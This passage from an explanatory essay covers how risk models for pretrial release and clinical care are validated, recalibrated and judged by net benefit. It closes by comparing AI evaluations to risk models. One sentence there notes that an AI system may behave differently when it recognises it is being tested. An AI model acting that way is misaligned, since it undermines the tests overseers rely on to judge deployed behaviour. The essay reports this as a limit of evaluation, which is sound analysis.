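$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\phi}{N\phi}}$$

To estimate its O:E ratio to within about 10%, a county needs around 900 people if 30% of them fail, but around 3,500 if only 10% do.

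Newer methods do this calculation for each measure and use the largest sample size. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of them do. The precision they wanted required 347 patients for the AUC, 423 for the O:E ratio and 949 for the calibration slope. A hospital that planned its study around the AUC would have too few patients to test calibration properly.

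They also simulated many studies of each size, assuming that the model's risks were exactly right, and looked at how much the calibration curves differed by chance:

| Patients | Events | Typical spread in observed risk at a given predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 |

With 100 events, a perfect model could easily look badly calibrated. Increasing the sample from 949 patients to 2,137 gains little, and Riley and colleagues doubt it is worth the cost. They found that a population with a narrower case mix would need more than 949 patients.

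These calculations require a guess at the performance the study is meant to measure. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replace the single guess with a range of plausible values in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*. A hospital can then choose a sample size that gives, say, a 90% chance of a narrow enough interval, rather than one that is narrow enough on average. They also propose choosing the sample size by how much additional data would improve the decision about using the model. In their COVID-19 example, this required far fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. The smaller study makes sense for a hospital with one decision threshold, but it may not support a different threshold later.

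### A tool that predicts twice as many failures as occur

Suppose a county tests a pretrial tool on 2,000 people it has released. Their predicted risks add up to 400 people missing a hearing or being arrested again, but the actual number is only 200. The tool's AUC is 0.70, the same as in the source population.

The O:E ratio is 200/400, or 0.50. Its standard error on the log scale is $\sqrt{0.9/200}$, or 0.067, so the 95% interval is

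$$e^{\,\log 0.50 \,\pm\, 1.96 \times 0.067} = 0.44 \text{ to } 0.57$$

The table compares this with a county that gets the same results from a tenth of the data:

| Measure | 2,000 people, 200 failures | 200 people, 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) | 0.50 (0.33 to 0.76) |
| AUC | 0.70 (0.66 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.58 to 0.82) |

Both counties can conclude that the tool predicts too many failures, since both intervals for the O:E ratio lie below 1. But the smaller county can't tell whether the predicted total is too high by a third or by a factor of three. It also can't tell whether the tool is poor or very good at ranking.

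The larger county should first check that it counted the same outcome over the same period as the source courts did. If it did, the tool is miscalibrated there. On average, people rated at 20% have had about half that risk. To see whether the error is similar at every level of risk, the county also needs the calibration slope and a calibration curve, each with an interval.

Riley and colleagues recommend a smooth curve fitted to everyone in the test. Many studies instead divide people into ten groups by predicted risk and plot one point for each group. For the heart attack model described earlier, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%. A plot of the ten points would have hidden the model's largest overestimates, which were at predicted risks above 40%.

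The intervals in the table treat the tool as fixed, which suits a county about to use it. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that a different development sample from the source population would have produced a slightly different model. In their case study, this variation accounted for 78% of the total uncertainty in the calibration slope but only 12% of that in the Brier score. This breakdown can help someone decide whether to pay for a larger test or a better model.

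The county should then repeat the analysis for important subgroups, each of which needs enough failures to analyze. In Sonoma, the Judicial Council of California required at least 200 people per group. It could compare 857 White and 718 Hispanic defendants, but there were only 128 Black defendants, so the test doesn't show whether the tool works equally well for them. Even 200 is a low minimum, since at Sonoma's rate of new charges, only about 35 people in a group that size would have one.

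The AUCs for White and Hispanic defendants were almost the same, but at the same score, Hispanic defendants had about 27% lower odds of new charges. The difference may be due to chance, because the researchers checked five outcomes and found a difference in only one. If it is real, the score overstates Hispanic defendants' risk of new charges relative to White defendants' risk, and comparing AUCs would not show this.

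The last step is to compare the tool with what the county does now. If the county already uses another tool, it can run both on the same people. If judges decide unaided, some of them can write down their own predictions before they see the scores. Without this comparison, the county will know how well the new tool performs but not whether it is an improvement.

### How a bad tool can pass

The tool in the example would pass any test that requires only an AUC of 0.70, although it predicts twice as many failures as occur. Verbal grades based on AUC have the same weakness. On the scale used in Sonoma, an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 is "good" and 0.71 or higher is "excellent", so the PSA was rated "excellent" there for predicting missed hearings and new arrests.

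The Hosmer–Lemeshow test does assess calibration. It groups people by predicted risk, usually into ten groups, and combines the gaps between observed and predicted events into one p-value. But the result depends heavily on sample size. If a tool predicts 12 failures among 60 people and 6 occur, it will probably pass the test. If it predicts 20,000 among 100,000 people and 19,400 occur, it will probably fail the test, although an O:E ratio of 0.97 is excellent.

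Dropping unusable records can do more damage than either of these, because no interval accounts for it and people with messy records may well fail more often than others. Suppose the county in the example had released 2,500 people but left 500 of them out of the data because it couldn't find their court records. If the tool predicted 100 failures among those 500 and 150 occurred, the true O:E ratio for all 2,500 would be 350/500, or 0.70, which is outside the interval of 0.44 to 0.57.

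Studies like these often lose many of their cases, as happened in New Mexico, where release logs were missing. In Sonoma, 5,240 assessments yielded only 1,761 usable bookings. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since people who stay in jail have no outcome to record. The Judicial Council of California published the count at each stage, so readers can see the size of the loss. A county can also compare the scores of the people it dropped with the scores of those it kept. If they differ a lot, it should be wary of its result.

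### Testing at several sites

Developers with data from several sites can estimate how well their method is likely to perform at a new one. They leave out one site, build the model on the others and test it on the site they left out. They repeat this for each site, then build the final model on all the data. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this because it shows how much performance varies between sites, which a random split of the pooled data would hide. Researchers can test an existing tool at each site separately, without rebuilding it.

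Reporting only the average would discard most of this information. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* pooled results from 364 family doctors' practices for QRISK2, a British heart risk score. The average AUC was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.826 to 0.833), but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. If the practices' true AUCs roughly follow a bell curve, about one in six is below 0.80.

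Even the bottom of QRISK2's prediction interval is still respectable. But a prediction interval applies only to sites like those in the study. All 364 practices were in Britain, so this interval would be a poor guide to how well QRISK2 would work at a clinic in India.

### Whether a model can ever be called validated

Debray and colleagues consider the word "validation" misleading because it suggests a yes-or-no answer, when the purpose is to measure performance. Van Calster and colleagues think no model is permanently validated. EuroSCORE, the model for deaths after heart surgery, shows why. At the start of a study that ran from 2001 to 2011, 4.1% of British and Irish patients died, and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. The O:E ratio had fallen from 0.73 to 0.37, so a hospital still relying on the early result ten years later would have badly underestimated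 how much the model overpredicted deaths.

Youssef and colleagues want to replace external validation with tests at each site, before it starts using a model and regularly afterwards. They argue that many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on its patients' biology. They would want an explanation if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also note that staff at different hospitals respond differently to the same prediction, which only a local test can capture.

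Their proposal includes fine-tuning the model on data from the silent period. A hospital that does this needs new data to test the adjusted model, because the same data can't be used for both training and an independent test.

Builders of general tools reply that small sites lack the data. A county that releases 300 people a year, of whom 10% fail, needs almost seven years to observe 200 failures, and by then its population may have changed. Small groups within a county are even harder to study. In Policy Research Associates' *Do Pretrial Risk Assessments Perform Equitably for All?* (2024), the researcher Violette Cloud says that samples of Native American participants are usually very small. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) recommended limiting how the county uses the score for missed hearings and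 repeating the study with more data and a more representative sample.

Pooled evidence is steadier and often good enough for ranking people by risk, as it was in the 12 Static-99R samples that Palo Alto University describes. In those samples, it was a much weaker guide to the reoffending rate at any given score. Local tools may also have an advantage where there are enough data to build them. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises a 2018 study that recommended them over general tools. APPR itself accepts that adapting the PSA to a site might improve it, and Advancing Pretrial's *Why It Matters* describes a research project to test this.

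A small county doesn't have to choose between its own data and everyone else's. It can average them on the log scale, giving the local O:E ratio the weight

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

where $\tau$ is how much true ratios differ between sites and SE is the error in the local estimate. Take the smaller county in the example, which has 20 failures and an O:E ratio of 0.50, and suppose the average elsewhere is 1. If $\tau$ is 0.4, close to what the 12 studies of the deep vein thrombosis model imply, the local result gets 78% of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.58. If sites barely differ and $\tau$ is 0.1, it gets 18% and the estimate is 0.88.

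So the weight given to the local result should depend on how much sites vary. When they vary as much as they did for the thrombosis model, even 20 local failures are more informative about the O:E ratio than a precise average from other sites. With 200 failures, the local result would get 97% of the weight. This method assumes that the county is similar to the sites in the pool. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, in *What is Validation?*, warns that an agency risks misusing a tool if the people it was developed on differ significantly from the people the agency assesses.

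### What courts and legislatures have required

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by using COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending, when sentencing him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that any report containing COMPAS scores must warn judges about the tool's limits. The warnings had to state, among other things, that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, that nobody had yet completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin, and that such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.

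The court did not require anyone to do the missing study, and it let judges keep using the scores without it. A warning like this is honest but not very useful, because a judge who reads it still can't tell whether the tool's risk estimates are about right for Wisconsin, twice as high as they should be, or half as high.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, including Static-99, the forerunner of Static-99R. By law, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the service had broken this duty because it had known for years of concerns about using the tools with Indigenous people and had not done the research to settle them.

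The Court found that the service had failed to check whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but did not find that they were inaccurate. It said that the service must at least study whether they worked differently for this group, and might have to stop using them depending on the results. But it issued a declaration of the law, without a deadline. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General reported that the service was still placing Indigenous prisoners in maximum security at a disproportionate rate. The security scale involved was not one of Ewert's five tools, and unequal placement does not prove that a scale predicts badly. A validation that reported the scale's calibration separately for Indigenous prisoners would help show whether it does.

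The California Legislature's *Pretrial release* (2019), usually known as SB 36, requires every local agency that uses a pretrial tool to validate it at least once every three years and publish the results. The agency must use its own most recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar jurisdiction in California, though the law doesn't define "similar". The original deadline for the first round was January 2021, but the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* gives it as July 2021. Three of the four tools it lists in the courts' pilot programme are named after Ohio or Virginia, so evidence from California was needed.

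SB 36 defines validation as using "scientifically accepted methods" to measure a tool's accuracy and reliability, along with any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. This is a stronger duty than the one in *Loomis* because it requires collecting local outcomes. But the law sets no minimum sample size or level of performance and doesn't mention calibration. An agency whose tool predicted twice as many failures as occurred could publish an AUC of 0.70, call the tool validated and keep using it unchanged.

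## Recalibrating a tool and deciding whether to use it

The county whose tool predicts twice as many failures as occur can correct the tool's probabilities using the outcomes it already has for 2,000 local people. It then has to decide whether the corrected tool would lead to better decisions than using no tool.

### Three ways to correct a model

Many risk models use the logistic formula, which turns a person's features $x_1$ to $x_k$ into a probability $p$:

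$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of the outcome. The intercept $\alpha$ sets the overall level of risk, and each weight $\beta$ sets how much one feature raises or lowers it. If $L$ is the log-odds that the original model gives someone, a simple correction has the form

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + bL$$

This is the equation that defines the calibration slope, except that the county now uses it to make predictions.

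The smallest repair fixes $b$ at 1 and estimates only $a$, which moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, recommends this repair where the outcome seems more or less common than in the source population. A larger repair estimates both $a$ and $b$. If $b$ is below 1, predictions become less extreme, which corrects for overfitting. The largest repair keeps the model's predictors but re-estimates the intercept and every weight from local data.

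*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applied all three repairs to a model that predicts whether a couple will have a baby over several cycles of IVF. Here are some of the model's numbers before and after each one (ICSI is a form of IVF in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg):

| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | All weights re-estimated |
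|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second cycle, compared with the first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| ICSI, compared with ordinary IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

The new intercept is almost the same as the old one, so the model's average prediction was already about right. The new slope shrank every weight by about a quarter, so the predictions had been too extreme. Only re-estimation could change the weights relative to one another. It removed the apparent advantage of ICSI and turned male infertility from a slight disadvantage into a slight advantage, though a weight that close to zero can change sign by chance.

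Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 papers that give advice on testing and updating models. Changing the intercept and slope is often enough when the original and new populations differ little. Re-estimating the coefficients makes sense when the predictors have different effects in the new population, but it takes more data because there are more numbers to estimate. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that re-estimation never did better than simpler updates and often needed far more data to do as well. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a new intercept alone will usually be too little for a model built on a small sample, because such a model is probably overfitted.

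A hospital can adjust the intercept and slope of a proprietary model without seeing inside it, because the adjustment requires only the predicted risks and the outcomes. A tool like the PSA gives scores instead of probabilities, so a jurisdiction can recalibrate it with a table of local outcome rates for each score, much like the separate norms for Static-99R.

### Correcting the county's tool

The county's tool predicted an average risk of 20%, but 10% of people failed. In log-odds, 20% is −1.39 and 10% is −2.20, so the county needs to lower everyone's log-odds by about 0.81. A person with a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, which the shift lowers to −1.66, a risk of about 16%. Halving every risk would give a similar answer here (15%), but it would turn 90% into 45%, whereas the shift turns it into 80%.

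The −0.81 is an approximation, because shifting everyone's log-odds by the gap between the log-odds of two average risks does not move the average risk by exactly the right amount. If half the people had a predicted risk of 10% and half had 30%, a shift of −0.81 would bring the average down to 10.4% rather than 10%. Statistical software fits the exact shift to the data, which in this example would be about −0.85.

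The shift also has a margin of error. With 200 failures, the person whose risk fell from 30% to 16% could have a corrected risk from about 14% to 18%. In the smaller county, with 20 failures, the range would be about 11% to 23%. Twenty failures are barely enough to estimate an intercept and far too few to re-estimate nine or ten weights.

The shift leaves everyone in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.70. But suppose the county gives extra supervision to anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. The original tool flags 800 of the 2,000 people, of whom 130 fail. The corrected tool flags only the 200 people whose original predicted risk was about 36% or more, of whom 55 fail.

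### Net benefit

The original tool finds more of the failures, and the corrected one raises far fewer false alarms. To say which is better, the county needs to weigh a missed failure against a false alarm. Net benefit does this with the decision threshold $p_t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, compare the last term to a currency exchange rate. At a threshold of 20%, the county accepts four false alarms for each failure it finds, so each false alarm counts as a quarter of a failure found. The original tool's net benefit is

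$$\frac{130}{2000} - \frac{670}{2000} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = -0.019$$

and the same calculation for the other policies gives:

| Policy | Flagged and fail | Flagged and don't fail | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 200 | 1,800 | −0.125 |
| Original tool | 130 | 670 | −0.019 |
| Corrected tool | 55 | 145 | +0.009 |

By the county's standard, using the original tool was worse than flagging no one. The difference comes from the 600 people whom only the original tool flagged. Of these, 75 (12.5%) failed, which is below the 20% rate at which the county considers supervision worthwhile. The tool correctly ranked these 600 below the other 200 people it flagged, but wrongly placed them above the threshold.

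A net benefit of 0.009 is worth as much as finding about 9 failures per 1,000 people with no false alarms. This gain is small, with a 95% interval of about 0.002 to 0.017 for 2,000 people, and the cost of running the tool could cancel it. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many tests someone would do to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the county would do at most 100 assessments to find one person who will fail, it should subtract 0.01, and even the corrected tool is no longer worth using.

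Whether a tool is worth using also depends on the threshold. Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men who may need a prostate biopsy, of whom 25 have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, the net benefit is 0.167 if every man has a biopsy and 0.164 if only those with a high marker do, so using the marker is slightly worse. At a threshold of 20%, the figures are 0.063 and 0.095, so the marker is clearly useful.

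Because people disagree about thresholds, Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable ones. In their example, a urologist rules out biopsies for patients with a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and doubts that many patients with a risk above 20% would refuse one. A court could set its range by asking how many people it would be willing to supervise needlessly for each one who would otherwise miss a hearing.

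Net benefit includes a gain for every failure that the tool flags. That is reasonable for a cancer that a surgeon can then remove, but here it assumes that supervision prevents missed hearings or new arrests. If it doesn't, the corrected tool can have a positive net benefit without reducing either.

### How often models do worse than no model

Gulati and colleagues calculated net benefit in 132 of their tests of heart models on trial data. They compared each model with the better of two default policies, treating everyone or treating no one, at thresholds from half the outcome rate to twice the outcome rate. The table gives the share of tests in which the model did worse than the default:

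| Version of the model | At half the outcome rate | At the outcome rate | At twice the outcome rate | Somewhere in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| New intercept | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| New intercept and slope | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All weights re-estimated | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

The contrast between 91% and 8% is partly arithmetic. When the threshold equals the outcome rate $\phi$, treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of zero. If a model flags a share $s$ of the people who have the outcome and a share $f$ of those who don't, its net benefit at that threshold is $\phi(s-f)$. This is positive for almost any model that ranks people better than chance, however wrong its probabilities are. At other thresholds, one of those two policies is already good, and a model has to be fairly accurate to beat it.

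Gulati and colleagues therefore advise using models of ordinary quality only for decisions where the threshold is near the average risk, especially if nobody can update the model locally. The county's threshold of 20% is twice its failure rate, so it is using its tool where models often do harm. Even among models that ranked the new patients well, with an AUC above 0.7, 65% did worse than a default policy at some threshold in the range.

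They also caution that this way of counting may be too pessimistic. A model counts as harmful if it falls below the default at a single threshold, even if it is useful at most others, including the ones doctors use. They chose the range of thresholds without considering which ones would make sense for each treatment. Even a tiny shortfall counts, which may be why re-estimation appears to do slightly more harm than the simpler repair at twice the outcome rate.

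The improvement after updating is probably slightly overstated, because Gulati and colleagues tested each model on the same trial data they used to update it. A model with newly fitted weights will usually do less well on the next group of patients. Even so, changing the intercept and slope removed a median of 93% of the calibration error, and re-estimating the weights hardly improved on that. Adjusting only the intercept and slope therefore seems the best choice for a hospital with limited data.

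### Corrections that go out of date

A correction may not stay accurate beyond the years its data came from. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, increasingly overestimated deaths in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. If a hospital with average results had corrected the model in 2001, with a shift of about −0.33, the corrected model would have predicted twice as many deaths as occurred in 2011.

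Predicted mortality rose while actual mortality fell. Predictions rose because patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Van Calster and colleagues report that surgeons may have become willing to operate on such patients because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, and the same improvements kept more of them alive. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* reports that developers replaced the model with EuroSCORE II in 2012 and have since produced EuroSCORE 3.

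Some kinds of model can drift faster than others. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) describes the seven veterans' hospital models mentioned earlier, built on admissions in 2003 and tested on each of the next nine years. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions over this period, and all seven models came to overpredict it. The overprediction kept growing in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the machine-learning ones. This is one outcome in one hospital system, so it isn't a good reason to prefer machine learning in general. The study's advice to update a model when its performance starts to change quickly, not just once a year, is more widely useful.

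A hospital that watches only the AUC will miss this kind of calibration drift. *Validation is not enough*, which followed several clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration worsened before discrimination did, often while the AUC still looked acceptable. The decline was more closely associated with data problems, such as more missing inputs or late results, than with changes in the patients. That is helpful because a hospital can count missing inputs every week but may wait months or years for outcomes.

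Few institutions seem to keep their models up to date. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 56 models found in clinical use, 13% had been updated after launch. The true share may be higher, since hospitals often publish soon after launch and may not report later changes.

### Tools that change the outcomes they predict

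Once a tool is out of silent mode, people act on its predictions, and when they prevent an event, the tool appears to have overestimated the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of doctors who are warned that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure and prevent it with fluids and drugs.

The same thing could happen in the county. The corrected tool flags 200 people, of whom 55 would fail to appear in court. Suppose the county sends them reminders and arranges transport, and this prevents 22 of the failures. The flagged group's failure rate drops from 27.5% to 16.5%, and the county's O:E ratio drops from 1 to 0.89. An analyst who didn't know about the reminders and transport might conclude that the tool was overpredicting again and recalibrate it. Many of the 200 would then fall below the 20% threshold and lose that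 help.

Good results after deployment can be just as misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

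Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. After the hospital starts using the model, 20 more patients die. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would mistake the change for a success.

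Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple case, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it is useless for decision-making. If treatment had changed anyone's outcome, the old probabilities would no longer fit. The result follows from their assumptions, including that doctors previously treated everyone alike, but "useless" is too strong for some purposes. For example, a court might use a tool to identify people who never needed monitoring and stop monitoring them. Their failure rate and the tool's calibration would stay the same, but they would be freer and the court would save money.

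Monitoring therefore has to record what staff did after each prediction as well as what happened to the person. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* uses causal methods to distinguish a failing model from one whose alerts lead to successful treatment. This is easiest when only flagged patients receive a new treatment, and hardest when doctors also start treating more unflagged patients for other reasons, such as a change in the standard of care.

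A more direct approach is to compare outcomes with and without the tool. Binuya and colleagues report that methodologists prefer trials that randomly assign whole clinics or hospitals to use a model or carry on as before. A county could do something similar by first introducing the tool in a few randomly chosen courtrooms. It would then learn whether fewer people miss court or get arrested when judges have the score, which it can't learn from calibration.

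### When to refuse a tool

Poor calibration is rarely enough reason to reject a tool if the institution has enough outcomes to correct it. Poor ranking is more serious because changing the intercept and slope can't improve it, and re-estimating the weights helps only if the predictors carry useful information locally. The PSA's violence flag had an AUC of 0.52 in Multnomah County, and changing the intercept and slope would not have raised it.

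An institution should also reject a tool that, even after correction, doesn't improve decisions at the thresholds the institution would use. Binuya and colleagues note that a model may rank cases well by risk and be well calibrated but still be clinically useless if nearly all its predictions fall on the same side of the threshold. If staff can't say what level of risk would change what they do, there is no threshold to test and no reason to calculate the risk.

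People who decide against using a risk model can follow a simple rule instead of relying on intuition. When researchers found that the pooled cohort equations overestimated heart risk, some argued for dropping the risk calculation and offering statins to the kinds of people who had benefited from them in trials. Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, cite this debate as an example of the consequences miscalibration can have. A model needs to perform better than alternatives such as this kind of rule.

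Some institutions will never be able to check or correct their tool, because they can't link scores to outcomes or the vendor won't let them adjust it. They can reasonably use a tool to rank people for extra help if it has ranked well in many similar places, but they have little justification for using its probabilities to detain anyone. The same applies when the recorded outcome isn't the one that matters, such as when arrests stand in for crimes, because recalibration would only fit the tool more closely to the wrong outcome.

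Some critics argue that certain predictive uses should not go ahead however well calibrated the tool is. Civil commitment is the clearest case, because the state detains a man for something he has not yet done. If every man held had a true risk of 55%, about 45 of every 100 would not have reoffended if released, and none of them could prove it while locked up. Critics object to detaining someone because of how other people with similar records behaved, particularly when the predictors include things he can't change, such as his past convictions. Better calibration would make the estimate of average risk more accurate but would not address this objection.

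The usual reply extends the earlier defence of pretrial tools, which is that someone has to make a prediction anyway and unaided judgement is probably worse. Unaided judgement is also harder to check, so banning the tool would leave the detention in place and make its errors harder to see.

This reply is convincing for pretrial release, where a judge has to decide right away whether to let someone go. It works less well for civil commitment, because the critics are really objecting to the law, which a legislature could change. It fails when the tool creates the practice, for example if having a score leads a county to monitor people it used to release without conditions. The critics' objection is weak when a high score leads to a reminder or a lift to court, because a false alarm then does the person almost no harm.

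## Whether AI test results carry over to real use

An AI evaluation does the job of a risk model when developers use it to forecast how a system will behave after release. Its score stands for the chance of something that has not happened yet, usually a failure or some kind of misbehaviour in real use. The other terms match up as follows:

| In a hospital or court | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
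| Risk model | The test, its grading method and the rule for reading a score as a forecast |
| Person with a score | AI system with a score |
| Outcome | Failure or misbehaviour in real use |
| Discrimination | Whether systems that do better on the test also do better in use |
| Calibration | Whether a predicted failure rate matches the rate in use |
| Case mix | The mix of tasks, users and languages |

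A company can choose between two systems from their ranking alone, but it needs a failure rate to decide whether either is reliable enough to handle insurance claims, because the better one may still fail too often.

Many published safety scores don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, gives results on difficult conversations chosen because OpenAI's existing models had handled them badly. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in about 18% of them. The same report estimates the rate in ordinary ChatGPT conversations at 0.056%, roughly 300 times lower. OpenAI says that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average use.

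An evaluator who knows the case mix in real use can correct for some of this gap. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out when such a correction works for tests in which people rate a system's answers. Let $W$ stand for the answer and the relevant facts about the person rating it, $Y$ for the rating, $s$ for the test and $t$ for real use. The condition is

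$$P_s(Y \mid W) = P_t(Y \mid W)$$

Test results can be corrected for real use if the same kind of person gives the same answer the same rating in both settings, and only the mix of people and answers differs. Risk models have to meet the same condition. Suppose a chatbot answers 2% of English questions and 8% of Swahili questions badly. A test with 90% English and 10% Swahili questions gives a failure rate of 2.6%. Correcting for a service where half the questions are in Swahili raises the expected rate to 5%. This correction fails if the service's Swahili questions are harder than the ones in the test.

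Guerdan and colleagues also protect against errors in the weights. They train a model to predict human ratings and average its predictions over the answers in real use. They then correct that average using the human ratings from the test, weighted to match real use, to estimate how far off the predictions are. The result is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. Tests on wholly or partly simulated data show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but nobody knows how often they hold in practice.

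### Where the comparison breaks down

A hospital can list its patients, but nobody has a list of the tasks people will bring to an AI system. The closest substitute is a company's record of past conversations, which is incomplete. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT records to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They had to leave out business customers, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

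AI systems also change much faster than risk models. The PREVENT equations are the same in every clinic, but a developer may replace an AI system's model, instructions or tools within months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of a system rather than about AI in general.

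Even the people running a system may not know why it changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked reviewers' ratings of an AI agent that conducts interviews. The largest jump in quality, about a third of a standard deviation, came around 1 June 2026, seven weeks after the last recorded release. That release may have had a delayed effect, someone may have made an unrecorded change, or the agent may have started interviewing different people. The change log did not contain enough information to tell which explanation was right.

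Users also adapt to new models. If a new model can handle longer programming projects, people will give it longer ones, and last month's records will contain few examples of these. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a patient's chance of a heart attack doesn't depend on whether a researcher is watching.

AI developers also have far fewer scored cases than the developers of a heart-risk score, who can compare predictions with outcomes for millions of people. An AI developer has only a handful of earlier models from which to learn how test scores relate to behaviour in use.

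AI developers have two advantages over developers of medical risk models. They can observe many failures within days of release, while checking a ten-year heart risk score against outcomes takes ten years. They can also replay an old conversation with a new model, but a hospital cannot repeat last year's cases with a different treatment.

### New questions, languages and users

The mildest change to a test is to replace its questions with new ones of the same kind. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Static-99R showed a similar pattern, in that it ranked offenders by risk fairly consistently while the reoffending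 rate for a given score varied.

Language models pose an additional problem because the published test questions may be in their training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular benchmark. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

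Changing the language of a test affects the grading as well as the model being tested. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, members of the international network of AI safety institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Swahili. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts covering five kinds of harm. Both the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI system that graded the answers varied by language and kind of harm. A higher failure rate in one language could therefore come from weaker safeguards, worse grading, or both.

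Performance dropped most when ordinary people used the models. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models and 1,298 people in Britain on ten medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked.

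People in that study often left out symptoms or did not follow good suggestions. This problem differs from an unusual case mix, because the medical cases stayed the same while the source of the model's information changed. Today's models are much stronger than the three in the study and may be better at asking users for missing details. But testing a model alone would not measure that ability, because the model gets the whole case at once.

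### From test scores to finished work

Benchmark tasks are usually clearly defined and graded automatically, while an employer wants work it can use. If two models tie on an index that combines many benchmarks, one could still do clearly better when an employer grades both by hand on its own tasks, because the index averages over many skills and the employer needs only some of them. Another employer with different tasks might find the opposite order.

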